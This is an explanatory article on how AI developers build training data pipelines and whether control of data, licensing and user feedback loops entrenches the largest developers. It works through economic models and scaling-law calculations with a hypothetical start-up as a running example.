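# Control of Training Data and the Concentration of Power Among AI Developers

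## How training data is made and who controls each step

AI models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code, images, recordings, and judgments by people and other models about which answers are good. Developers collect, generate, filter, mix and label this data in a series of steps called a data pipeline. The person who decides what goes in at each step usually works for the developer. Publishers, economists, regulators and developers disagree about how much power those decisions confer, and over whom.

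As of late 2026, the leading developers (the few companies that train the most capable models at a given time) are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run, are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) in China, Mistral in France, and Amazon and Reflection in the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models at the start of December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

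Outsiders know the pipelines of the leading developers only in outline. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. These summaries include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family. None is longer than eight pages. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades such documents, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries a D+ each for usefulness. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is far more detailed and covers an open-weight model that the company built from scratch. Reflection is a challenger, though, and the leading developers may well handle some steps differently.

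### Three kinds of power

Arguments about training data often run together three kinds of power that need not go together.

Market power is power over rivals. Data can give a firm this power by acting as a barrier to entry, a disadvantage that new firms face and established firms do not, though economists dispute whether high cost alone counts. Market power can also come from foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input, or of customers, that they need to compete. An exclusive licence to a large news archive could do this. A steep price that every developer has to pay is harder to classify.

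Bargaining power is power over the people and companies that supply the data, and it can be seen in what they are paid and whether they can refuse. For example, the European Commission is investigating Google over the terms it sets for people who upload videos to YouTube. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI*, the Commission objects that anyone who uploads a video has to let Google use their data for purposes that include training generative models. Uploaders can refuse that term only by leaving YouTube.

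Whoever picks the training examples and writes the instructions for grading answers has power over what models say and do, because those choices affect which languages a model handles well and which requests it refuses.

One of these can exist without the others. Suppose ten evenly matched developers all copied the same websites and paid nobody. None would gain an advantage over the others from that data, but the site owners would still have no bargaining power. A company with no customers still has full control over how its own model answers.

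### Crawling, licensing and scanning

*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) sorts the raw material for training data into four categories: data a company already holds from its own products, data it licenses from others, public material it takes from the web, and data that AI systems generate.

Developers collect most public material with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their content. OpenAI runs GPTBot and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot, and both companies also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company began in December 2015, so it presumably took over older crawls. The developer decides which sites to visit, but a site's owner can object through robots.txt, a small file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. OpenAI designs its crawler to respect that file, and Anthropic respects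 it "where appropriate". Google also crawls the web to build its search index, and it offers publishers a separate control, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of training for Gemini models. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* reports that a Google executive confirmed in court that the search division may still train on those pages.

Only a website's operator can set these controls. People who write forum posts, or whose articles are reprinted on another site, can't set them for those pages. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) describes large-scale scraping as often done without explicit consent or compensation.

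Licensing adds a second decision-maker, the owner of the archive. Anthropic reports commercial licences for text and images. OpenAI answered the same yes-or-no question on the EU form with "other" and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives and metadata. Both companies also get private datasets from unnamed third parties. The people whose writing is in an archive may not be party to these deals.

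The remaining source is paper. Anthropic discloses that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts", which implies scanning. To train on scans, a developer needs software that converts page images into text. Reflection ran such software on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also train the models) to convert PDF files, which make up a large part of its data.

A hypothetical company, Tarn, has twelve staff and a few million euros, and wants to train a small model to answer builders' questions about construction rules. It can use Common Crawl for free and without negotiation. If it runs its own crawler, it depends on site owners not blocking a crawler they don't recognize. The technical standards that builders work from are behind a paywall, so Tarn needs permission and money to use them. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without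 Standardized Access* (2025) predicts that only a few large AI corporations will be able to buy high-quality archives. The prediction may or may not hold for Tarn, since it wants only one narrow archive.

### Filtering and mixing

Raw web text is mostly repetition and junk, so developers curate it before training by choosing, filtering, deduplicating and weighting the data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages and deleted exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. Excluding general pages in languages other than English, these held 111 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Removing near-duplicates cut the total to 53 trillion tokens, hand-built rules on features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score quality cut it to 9.7 trillion,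 about 9 percent of the 111 trillion.

Someone has to define quality before data can be filtered for it. For the English web, Reflection's staff wrote instructions for a strong language model, which labelled several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not. They then trained a small classifier to imitate those labels and ran it over the rest. One set of instructions therefore shaped the selection of trillions of tokens, and the people who wrote the pages had no part in it. Choices at this step can greatly change what is kept. Reflection calculated that a set of standard filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text that its own process kept. Developers also filter for safety and ethics, commonly with simple rules, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

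The labelling model in this procedure is a teacher model, which means its outputs are used to train or grade another model. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, call this an "auxiliary model". They count any data it produces as synthetic, including labels and scores, so by their definition synthetic data enters the pipeline well before anyone asks a model to write a training example. The teacher often belongs to another company. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) built two of its filters by further training Alibaba's Qwen models, and *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) used a small Qwen model to score text by how well the model could predict it.

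The next step after filtering is mixing, which means deciding how much of each kind of text to use and how often to repeat it. Reflection chose the following for Beam.

| Kind of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 | 35% | 1.5 |
| Web in other languages | 1.7 | 5% | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.6 | 35% | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 | 24% | 2.1 |
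| Other | 0.2 | 1% | 0.8 |

Reflection left some of its 1.7 trillion tokens of web text in other languages unused, while it went through its code more than twice. That makes sense for a company that wants a coding model, but it also affects how well the model will serve speakers of those languages, who had no say in the decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different typical mix, with 80 percent from web crawls and 10 percent code, although the two are not strictly comparable because Reflection counts technical web pages as code and science. The leading developers have not published such a breakdown, and Anthropic describes the mix behind Claude Fable 5 as "proprietary".

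Tarn can skip most of this work by using data that others have already filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took this approach, assembling about 450 billion tokens from public datasets, roughly 80 percent of them web text, and relying on the filtering that the datasets' makers had done. This costs little, but Tarn would also be accepting the makers' idea of quality. Reflection tested the classifiers behind two of those datasets on documents that its staff had picked and labelled by hand. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, but Reflection chose the test documents, so part of that gap may be a difference of taste. If Tarn would rather build its own filter, it will probably want to use a larger company's model to label documents.

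### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. For text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\log\frac{1}{p(w_1)} + \log\frac{1}{p(w_2 \mid w_1)} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1})}\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and p is the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next, given all the tokens before it. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness, so the model learns to predict whatever is in the data. This is why the choices about filtering and mixing matter so much.

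By this stage those choices have largely been made. Reflection fixed the order of its training text before the run began and kept a record linking every stretch of tokens to its source document. A developer that keeps such records can know precisely whose work it used. Outsiders cannot check this, even when the model is open-weight. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full data recipe.

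*The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls pretraining the most expensive phase of development. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks. OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Tarn could afford something nearer the scale of OPEN-1B, which had a training budget of 400 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of Beam's. It could also skip pretraining and start from an open-weight model, since releasing weights lets other organisations host and modify a model (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Tarn would then save most of its money, but it would be building on data choices that it had no part in and cannot inspect.

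### Post-training on human and model-made examples

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves by training it on examples, ratings and graded tasks.

Reflection began with an intermediate stage, for which many different open models rewrote licensed material, including advanced textbooks, as worked problems, tutorials and discussions. It used many models so that no single model's quirks would dominate the result. It then briefly trained its model on sample solutions written by an earlier version, before moving to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a teacher model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reflection gathered several million such tasks from public collections, outside vendors and its own generators,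 and kept nearly one million. It describes the vendors' tasks as high in quality and difficulty "but expensive". The run took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced more than 100 million attempts.

The leading developers draw on similar sources. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. It also generated synthetic data with its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and with specialised models, some of which came from other companies. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Practitioners at American organisations told Kapania and colleagues that models had also taken over much of the scoring that people used to do, because human reviewers could not keep up with the large volume of outputs each week. Some worried about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on model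 outputs. Others thought mixing in real data would prevent it.

Developers have the most direct power over what models say and do at this step. Reflection wrote its own test of harmful and harmless requests, and its staff decided which requests belonged in which group. Beam refused or deflected 88.9 percent of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of the harmless ones. Being paid to write examples does not give professionals a say in such decisions. The people whose writing trained the teacher model are even further removed, and the ethics specialists whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed warned that this distance takes away people's chances to contest how developers use data derived from their activities.

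To get good examples, Tarn can pay engineers to write and check answers. It is cheaper to have a larger company's model write them, but Tarn then also needs permission, because the terms of several leading developers forbid using their models' outputs to train a rival model. Tarn could avoid that problem by using an open-weight model under a permissive licence, if that model knows enough about building regulations.

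### The records that users create

After a model is released, its users produce more data, such as questions, corrections, ratings, and records of which code they kept or discarded. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and sessions in Codex, its coding agent, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise opts in, and it may add data from its own employees' use of unreleased models. Google trains on chats with its Gemini apps. Users can choose whether a company uses their records, but they cannot set a price or allow one kind of training while ruling out another.

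These records supply the data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. The loop strengthens only if the extra data improves the product enough to win more users, which is an empirical question. A rival cannot make up for missing records by crawling more of the web. *Data Focus and Control of Digital Infrastructures*, an unfinished draft, points out that data from sources such as Common Crawl mostly helps with pretraining and is less useful for training on human feedback.

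Tarn has no such records when it launches. It can ask its first customers for permission to keep their questions, or pay builders to try the product and report problems. It could also use a larger company's model to generate questions, though these may not be much like the ones people ask on a building site.

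## The case that control of data entrenches the largest developers

Most people who fear that data will entrench the largest developers accept that competition between AI models is strong today, but worry that it won't last. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) grants that prices have fallen and that many new developers have entered. But it argues that the important question is whether newcomers will be able to challenge the leaders in the long run, and it calls the risks "real, persistent and expected to intensify".

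The brief divides the industry into five parts, from chips to apps, and lists what could weaken competition in each. Data feedback loops appear under two of them: data, and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. In condensed form, the entries for those two parts are:

| Part of the industry | Features | Risks to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exclusive partnerships; feedback loops; reuse across a firm's services; bundling and tying | A few firms act as gatekeepers; rivals lose access to the best material; firms with many users pull further ahead; entrants struggle to train competitive models |
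| Foundation models | Feedback loops; models that help to improve themselves; high fixed costs; economies of scale; reputation | A few firms dominate; leaders stay ahead by learning more; only some customers get the best models; developers merge with cloud or app businesses |

The OECD does not estimate how large any of these risks is.

Competition authorities have made similar points. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for foundation models, report that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) drew attention in 2023 to uneven control over data, talent and computing power. A year later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned about firms that control critical inputs, and about companies that could use their strength in existing markets to distort competition in AI. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the FTC and the US Justice Department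 warned that a platform could buy data and "weaken rival platforms by denying them that data", as quoted by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that disagrees with the authorities.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, argued in 2025 that even cheap, interchangeable models would help the largest firms, because profit would go to whoever already had the customers. In January 2025 a low-cost model from DeepSeek caused the chipmaker Nvidia's share price to fall nearly 17 percent, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. These price changes reflect what investors expected. Most of AI Now's other evidence concerns cloud contracts and electricity, so it supports a claim about large firms in general better than a claim about data.

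Data itself may entrench the largest developers through four mechanisms: exclusive access, reuse across products, fixed legal and licensing costs, and the data feedback loop.

### Exclusive access

Suppose a developer signs an exclusive contract to train on a legal publisher's case notes. If its rivals can't find a good enough substitute, their models answer legal questions less well, and lawyers choose the first developer's product. The extra revenue then helps that developer outbid the others for the next archive.

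A company can get the same result without a contract if it owns the platform where people produce the material. Radsch points to Microsoft, which has trained models on content from LinkedIn and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Google trains on YouTube videos but doesn't sell that access, so rivals can't get it by paying more. It has told other companies that training on the videos would break YouTube's terms.

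The evidence on contracts is weaker. Radsch reviewed what companies have disclosed about their licensing deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". She accepts that licensed data is unlikely to decide who wins while exclusive deals remain rare. Her best-known example, the discussion site Reddit, is mixed. After making a deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, leaving Google as the only search engine with access. But Reddit also sold access to OpenAI, so at least two rival developers could train on the same posts.

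Radsch replies that a deal can work like an exclusive one without being formally exclusive. Some agreements tie a dataset to one company's cloud service, or pay the publisher partly in credits for the developer's AI tools. A publisher that has built its systems around those tools may find it costly to work with anyone else, though it remains free to do so. Because the parties keep the terms secret, outsiders can't tell how much a second developer would have to offer.

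### Reusing data from other products

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two firms could make one each. Data lends itself to such economies because training a model on a record doesn't use the record up. A search company has already paid to collect queries for ranking pages and selling advertising, so it can also train on them at little extra cost. A rival without a search engine would have to build one or pay people to write queries. The search company can then put its improved model into its search engine, where people use it and leave more records. Google has the most opportunity to do this, with more than 500 million users on each of fifteen services by Radsch's count.

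The same thing could happen to Tarn, the hypothetical company that wants to answer builders' questions. A competitor might already sell software for drawing building plans. Whenever a builder looked up a rule in that software, the competitor would get a real question and see which clause the builder opened. Tarn would have to buy its questions, and 50,000 at €4 each would cost €200,000, a noticeable part of its few million euros.

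The size of this advantage depends on whether the data from the first product suits the second. Holiday photographs and advertising clicks may do little to improve a model that writes code. Meta owned Facebook and Instagram, yet Korinek and Vipra describe it as a latecomer whose language models at first could not match the best ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's three leading developers, started with no large consumer product. Economies of scope can't explain how those two became leaders, though they might help Google remain one.

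### Legal and licensing costs

Negotiating data licences, keeping records of where material came from and answering legal claims can cost a small developer about as much as a large one. Suppose this work costs every developer €1 million a year. A developer with 2,000 paying customers would need €500 a year from each to cover it, while one with 50 million would need two cents. This invented example exaggerates the difference, because a large developer is a more attractive target for lawsuits and a licence may cost more for a widely used model.

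Legal uncertainty adds to the burden, because nobody can be sure in advance which uses of copyrighted web pages courts will allow. A rich company can take the risk and pay if it loses, whereas a start-up may fail to raise money until courts settle the question. Radsch also notes that Microsoft and Google have promised to cover copyright claims that business customers face over their AI products. A cautious building firm might therefore choose Microsoft over Tarn even if Tarn's answers were better. Microsoft would then also get the firm's usage records, if the contract let it train on them.

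Radsch argues that the established developers collected large amounts of unlicensed material before owners began to object, while newcomers now face paywalls, blocked crawlers and requests for payment. Because this disadvantage falls only on new firms, it counts as a barrier to entry even on a narrow definition that excludes any cost every developer has to pay, however high. The disadvantage would shrink if courts made the early collectors pay for what they took.

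### The data feedback loop as a formula

The feedback loop is the best-known of the four mechanisms. In work introduced by the Network Law Review, Schrepel and Pentland conclude that foundation models appear to compete "for the market rather than competing in the market", though they qualify this.

A simple formula shows what the loop requires. Let L be the leader's data lead over a rival, measured in useful records. Let d be the share of that lead that survives from one period to the next. It is normally below 1, because records go stale and the rival collects equivalents. Let k be the new lead that each unit of existing lead brings in through better quality and more users. Then

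$$L_{\text{next}} = (d + k)\,L$$

The lead grows if d + k is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table starts from a lead of 100 and sets d at 0.7. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Period | Lead if k = 0.2 (d + k = 0.9) | Lead if k = 0.4 (d + k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 121 |
| 5 | 59 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |

In both columns, the leader has more data than its rival in every period, and the extra data wins it extra users. But this entrenches the leader only in the right-hand column. The existence of a feedback loop is therefore not enough to show entrenchment. When d is 0.7, k must also be above 0.3.

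The value of k comes from multiplying three numbers: how much one more unit of data improves the product, how many users that improvement attracts, and how many useful records those users leave. If any of the three is close to zero, so is k. A developer gains few new users from better quality if people never switch products, and it gains little data from users who refuse to let it train on their chats.

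k may also fall as the lead grows, because the millionth question about planning permission teaches a model less than the thousandth did. Suppose k is 0.4 when the lead is 100 and drops by 0.001 for every further unit. The lead then grows ever more slowly and settles at 200, where k has fallen to 0.3. The leader permanently has more data, but if the extra records no longer improve its product, customers won't notice the difference.

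The other mechanisms can keep a lead alive even when the loop is too weak to do so. Say exclusive contracts and data from other products add a fixed amount b to the lead in every period:

$$L_{\text{next}} = (d + k)\,L + b$$

Suppose 70% of a leader's lead carries over each period (d = 0.7), the feedback loop adds back 20% (k = 0.2), and a separate supply of data that rivals lack adds 10 points (b = 10). A lead of 100 would then stay at 100 indefinitely. Without the separate supply, it would fall to about 35 after ten periods. Much of the case would therefore still hold if a study found a weak feedback loop, as long as the leader had such a supply.

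### Setting the conditions of supply

Radsch thinks regulators pay too much attention to who holds which datasets. She distinguishes three sources of power: the data a company already has, the feedback from products in use, and what she calls governance power, the ability to decide who gets access to data, on what terms and for what purpose. She thinks market power increasingly comes from governance power, because it shapes the data that people will produce in future.

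A platform can build such power in small steps, without owning its users' posts. It changes its terms so that users of the free version agree to let it train on what they write unless they find the setting that turns this off. It forbids outsiders to copy the same material, and either keeps it for its own models or sells access at a price it chooses. Website owners face a related choice if refusing Google's crawler would make them lose their place in search results. In the formula, this kind of control raises b by securing a steady supply of data, and raises d by making it harder for rivals to collect a replacement.

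Radsch also uses the framework to explain why competition authorities may miss the problem. They usually define a market and ask whether a firm dominates it. An authority that studies search won't count the advantage that search data gives a company in AI, and one that studies AI may not ask how the company got the data.

Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The cases she cites show that large companies can set terms for others, but not how far this holds rivals back, because she does not measure how much any category of data improves a model. The idea of governance power is also so broad that almost any contract, default setting or product design could count as an example. A regulator would need some way to pick out the ones that keep competitors from getting data they can't replace.

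### What economic models add

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, built a mathematical model of two firms that learn from their customers. The firms compete on price in an endless series of periods, and in the basic version one of them wins all the customers each time. The value of firm i's product to a customer is

$$s_i + f_i\left(\min\{N_i, \bar{N}_i\}\right)$$

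Here s is the product's value before any learning. N is the number of periods the firm has already won, which represents how much data it has. The function f turns data into extra value until N reaches N̄, after which more data adds nothing.

Suppose first that two firms each pool what they learn from all their customers, as a traffic app does. The firm that wins one period then has a growing advantage and wins every later period. Both firms know this, so both may sell below cost to win the data. This gives the OECD's worry some support, since we would expect firms competing for a lasting advantage to charge low prices today.

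But the firm with more data does not always win. Say an established firm's product is worth 15 to customers, 10 before learning and 5 from data, and it has reached its ceiling. An entrant's product is worth 10 at first but will be worth 17 once it has learned all it can. The entrant can win by selling at a loss until its data catches up, provided that it cares enough about later profits. If one period of customers is enough to teach it everything, it has to value next period's profit at 71 percent or more of this period's. If the benefit arrives only after five periods, the figure rises to about 93 percent. (The numbers are made up, and the percentages follow from the model.)

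Hagiu and Wright also found that, in the basic version of their model, the firm that creates the most value over time wins, so a lasting lead does not prove that customers are worse off. This changes if a product both learns from all its users together and adapts to each of them. Each customer then finds it harder to leave, and wants to be where other customers will be in future. If everyone expects the established firm to stay on top, it may do so even when a rival would serve them better. A chatbot that trains on everyone's conversations and remembers each user's preferences has both features, so their reasoning gives more cause for concern about chatbots than about traffic apps. However, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, in which a product such as a telephone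 becomes more useful because other people have one.

Several of the model's assumptions affect how well it fits AI developers. It assumes that data never goes stale (d = 1), which makes leads last longer than they would in practice. It also assumes that both firms know everything about each other, pay nothing to stay in business and can fund losses for as long as they choose. These assumptions favour entrants. Without them, Tarn might run out of money in the second year even if its product would eventually be worth more.

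Korinek and Vipra consider the fixed costs that Hagiu and Wright leave out. They make a verbal argument based on the history of online platforms, where a first mover met a rush of competitors, everyone lost money for years, and one or a few survivors then earned monopoly profits. They expect rising training costs to push AI in the same direction. In another purely illustrative example, if customers' payments leave €10 billion a year to cover training, the market has room for ten developers when each has to spend €1 billion, but only two when each has to spend €5 billion. Korinek and Vipra stress that the market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether costs or revenues will rise faster.

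They give data a smaller role than Radsch does. They consider computing power the largest input and write that user data "is not the main source of quality gains", which implies a low k. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to more data fall fast enough. They give more weight to proprietary archives, because good public text is running out and large technology companies control much of what people produce online. They also describe a loop in which data is secondary, where a developer with better models can use them to build the next models faster. If that loop turns out to be the strong one, the largest developers could become entrenched even if everyone had the same data.

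### Predictions that could be checked

If the feedback loop is strong enough to entrench a leader, developers with many users should pull further ahead of those with similar computing budgets but few users. The gap should grow most in areas where users leave informative records, such as coding, where a developer can see which suggestions people kept. Comparing open-weight and closed models can't test this, because some open-weight developers, such as Alibaba, also have huge numbers of customers.

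A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes user records, then repeat the comparison with increasingly large sets of records. If control of data entrenches the largest developers, the benefit from adding user records should still be growing at the scale those developers have reached. At present only a large developer could run this experiment, though a regulator could ask for the results.

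If exclusive access to data entrenches the largest developers, exclusive clauses will become more common as good public text runs short, and developers without access to an archive will do worse on questions about its subject even after they have tried substitutes. If legal and licensing costs entrench them, small developers will sign a falling share of licences and lose business customers who ask for protection against copyright claims.

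The platform history that Korinek and Vipra describe also implies a shake-out. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse in AI investment could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. If data is what protects those firms, the survivors should be the companies with the most users and the best archives, while companies with plenty of computing power but little data of their own should be among those that fail or sell. The survivors should then be able to raise prices for models of a given quality without attracting new competitors. This prediction needs a date, because otherwise any year of falling prices can be explained as an early stage of the competition.

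## The case that data is no lasting barrier to new developers

Abbott and Marar (2026), both at the Mercatus Center, make the fullest case against the competition authorities' worries in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* They accept that developers need data and that good data costs money, but they expect newcomers to keep finding it, buying it or managing with less of it. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, also argues that people who fear a data monopoly confuse valuable data with essential data.

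### When a cost is a barrier

Abbott and Marar treat the price of training data as a start-up cost like those every new business faces. They apply a test from the economists McAfee, Mialon and Williams, under which a cost is a barrier only if it hinders entry and thereby leaves consumers worse off than a policy to address it would. If a new developer needs €500 million of data, investors may turn it down because they don't expect to earn the money back. On this view the refusal may be good for consumers, since the money can do more elsewhere. Abbott and Marar also quote the competition researchers Manne and Auer, who point out that established firms use data to improve their products. Such improvements can make entry harder, but calling them all barriers would mean calling competition itself a barrier.

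Under this test, whether something is a barrier depends on what the remedy would do. Suppose a start-up, Tarn, stays out of the market because an archive costs €5 million, and a law forcing the owner to charge less would lead the owner to stop updating it. The price keeps Tarn out, but under this test it isn't a barrier. An economist who reserves the word for costs that only newcomers bear would instead ask whether established developers had also paid €5 million. Economists using these two definitions could therefore agree on the facts about Tarn but disagree about whether the price is a barrier.

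Abbott and Marar argue that investors will fund a promising entrant if capital markets work efficiently and without much uncertainty. That is a big condition in an industry where courts are still deciding what developers may copy. They list what independent developers had raised by March 2024: $5 billion for Anthropic, $641 million for Aleph Alpha, $553 million for Mistral, $435 million for Cohere and $321 million for AI21 Labs. Investors clearly did fund entrants, but only Anthropic, which had raised almost eight times as much as the next company, is among today's leading developers. Investors may simply have picked the best team, but the list gives little reason to think that the amount of capital is unimportant.

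### Many buyers and the right data

Training on an archive doesn't use it up, so the owner can sell the same access to every developer willing to pay. Abbott and Marar conclude that owners have an incentive to sell to large and small firms alike. Whether they do depends on how much one buyer would pay to keep the others out. If three developers would each pay €4 million for shared access, the owner can earn €12 million. A leader that expects to lose €20 million in profit once its rivals have the archive would pay up to €24 million to be the only buyer, and the owner would earn more by accepting an offer near that figure. Radsch's finding that exclusive clauses are very rare suggests that exclusive access has seldom been worth that much to any developer so far. Abbott opposes any general duty to share data but accepts that authorities should investigate exclusive contracts over data that rivals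 can't do without.

The kind of data can also matter more than the amount. Abbott and Marar give the example of face recognition in a large American city, where 100,000 varied faces would make a more accurate system than a million faces of one gender or race. Abbott adds that data from consumer search may do little for medical coding or chip design, and that a start-up selling a tax-compliance assistant doesn't need to beat the best general chatbot. Tarn fits this description. It could connect an open-weight model to a database of building rules that the model consults before each answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and do very little training of its own.

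This argument implies that masses of miscellaneous user data give platforms less of an advantage, but that the right data gives whoever holds it more. If one publisher controls the standards that builders work from, no quantity of web pages will replace them. Tarn's prospects are also little evidence of whether a newcomer could train a general model to rival Claude or GPT, because Tarn would be building on another developer's general model.

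Abbott and Marar support their case with historical examples, again from Manne and Auer. Google overtook Yahoo, Microsoft fell behind Google and Apple in phone software, and TikTok rose to prominence against Instagram, although the newcomers began with fewer users. ChatGPT then outdid the chatbots of companies with far more user data than OpenAI had. Manne and Auer credit good product design.

These cases show that a firm rich in user data can still lose, but not that a newcomer can manage without the data it needs. Google's original ranking method relied on the links between web pages, which anyone could crawl, and Abbott and Marar themselves note that OpenAI trained GPT-3 entirely on public data. Both newcomers lacked users but had the data they needed. Radsch's worry is about the next newcomer, which will find much of that data behind paywalls or closed to crawlers.

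### What another trillion tokens adds

Abbott and Marar also argue that each addition to a large dataset is worth less than the one before. They give no formula, but AI researchers have one. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to produce the best-known example, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

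$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because human text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Doubling D divides the third term by 2 to the power β.

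Hoffmann and colleagues put β at 0.2849, which means each doubling of the data removes about 18 percent of the loss due to limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of a published chart, refitted the formula and got 0.3658, or about 22 percent per doubling. The original estimate was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its users later confirmed. The table applies the corrected values (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43) to a model with 70 billion parameters.

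| Training tokens (trillions) | Loss due to limited data | Total loss | Fall in loss from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 1.984 | |
| 2 | 0.066 | 1.965 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 1.950 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 1.938 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 0.031 | 1.930 | 0.009 |

Going from 8 trillion to 16 trillion tokens takes eight times as much new text as going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion, but reduces the loss by less than half as much. The correction supports Abbott and Marar's argument. Under the original numbers, limited data adds 0.157 to the loss at a trillion tokens, nearly twice the corrected figure, so a data-rich firm would have more to gain.

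A rival with 8 trillion tokens could match a leader with 16 trillion by making its model about 40 percent larger. The larger model would even need less computation to train, by the usual estimate that computation grows with parameters times tokens, but it would cost more to run each time someone asked it a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers now train small models on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a training budget, because small models cost less to run. In this range, a shortage of data looks more like a higher running cost than a barrier to entry.

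The table extrapolates the formula beyond the original runs, which used at most about 500 billion tokens. Small differences in loss may also hide larger differences in what a model can do. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) warns that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks. More importantly for the argument about barriers, the formula treats all tokens as draws from the same mix of text, so it doesn't measure what a developer loses by having no case law or building standards.

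Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their result that a developer with more computing power should enlarge the model and the dataset in roughly equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation requires about ten times the text. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60 percent for Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computing budget and about a quarter of the data. They projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about sixteen times the unique text used to train Reflection's Beam. Returns to additional data diminish when the model stays the same size, but the leading developers keep building larger models.

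Later researchers changed the formula itself. The 2022 version doesn't distinguish fresh text from text that a model has already seen. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the two, writing D for unique examples and T for all examples processed, repeats included:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

$$h = \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}$$

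L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The first part of h grows when a large model has few unique examples, because the model then overfits, meaning it learns the quirks of those examples and does worse on new ones. The other two parts shrink as training continues and as the model grows. Bryant and Liu fitted their formula and five others to some training runs, then used each to predict the results of larger runs. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 such tests.

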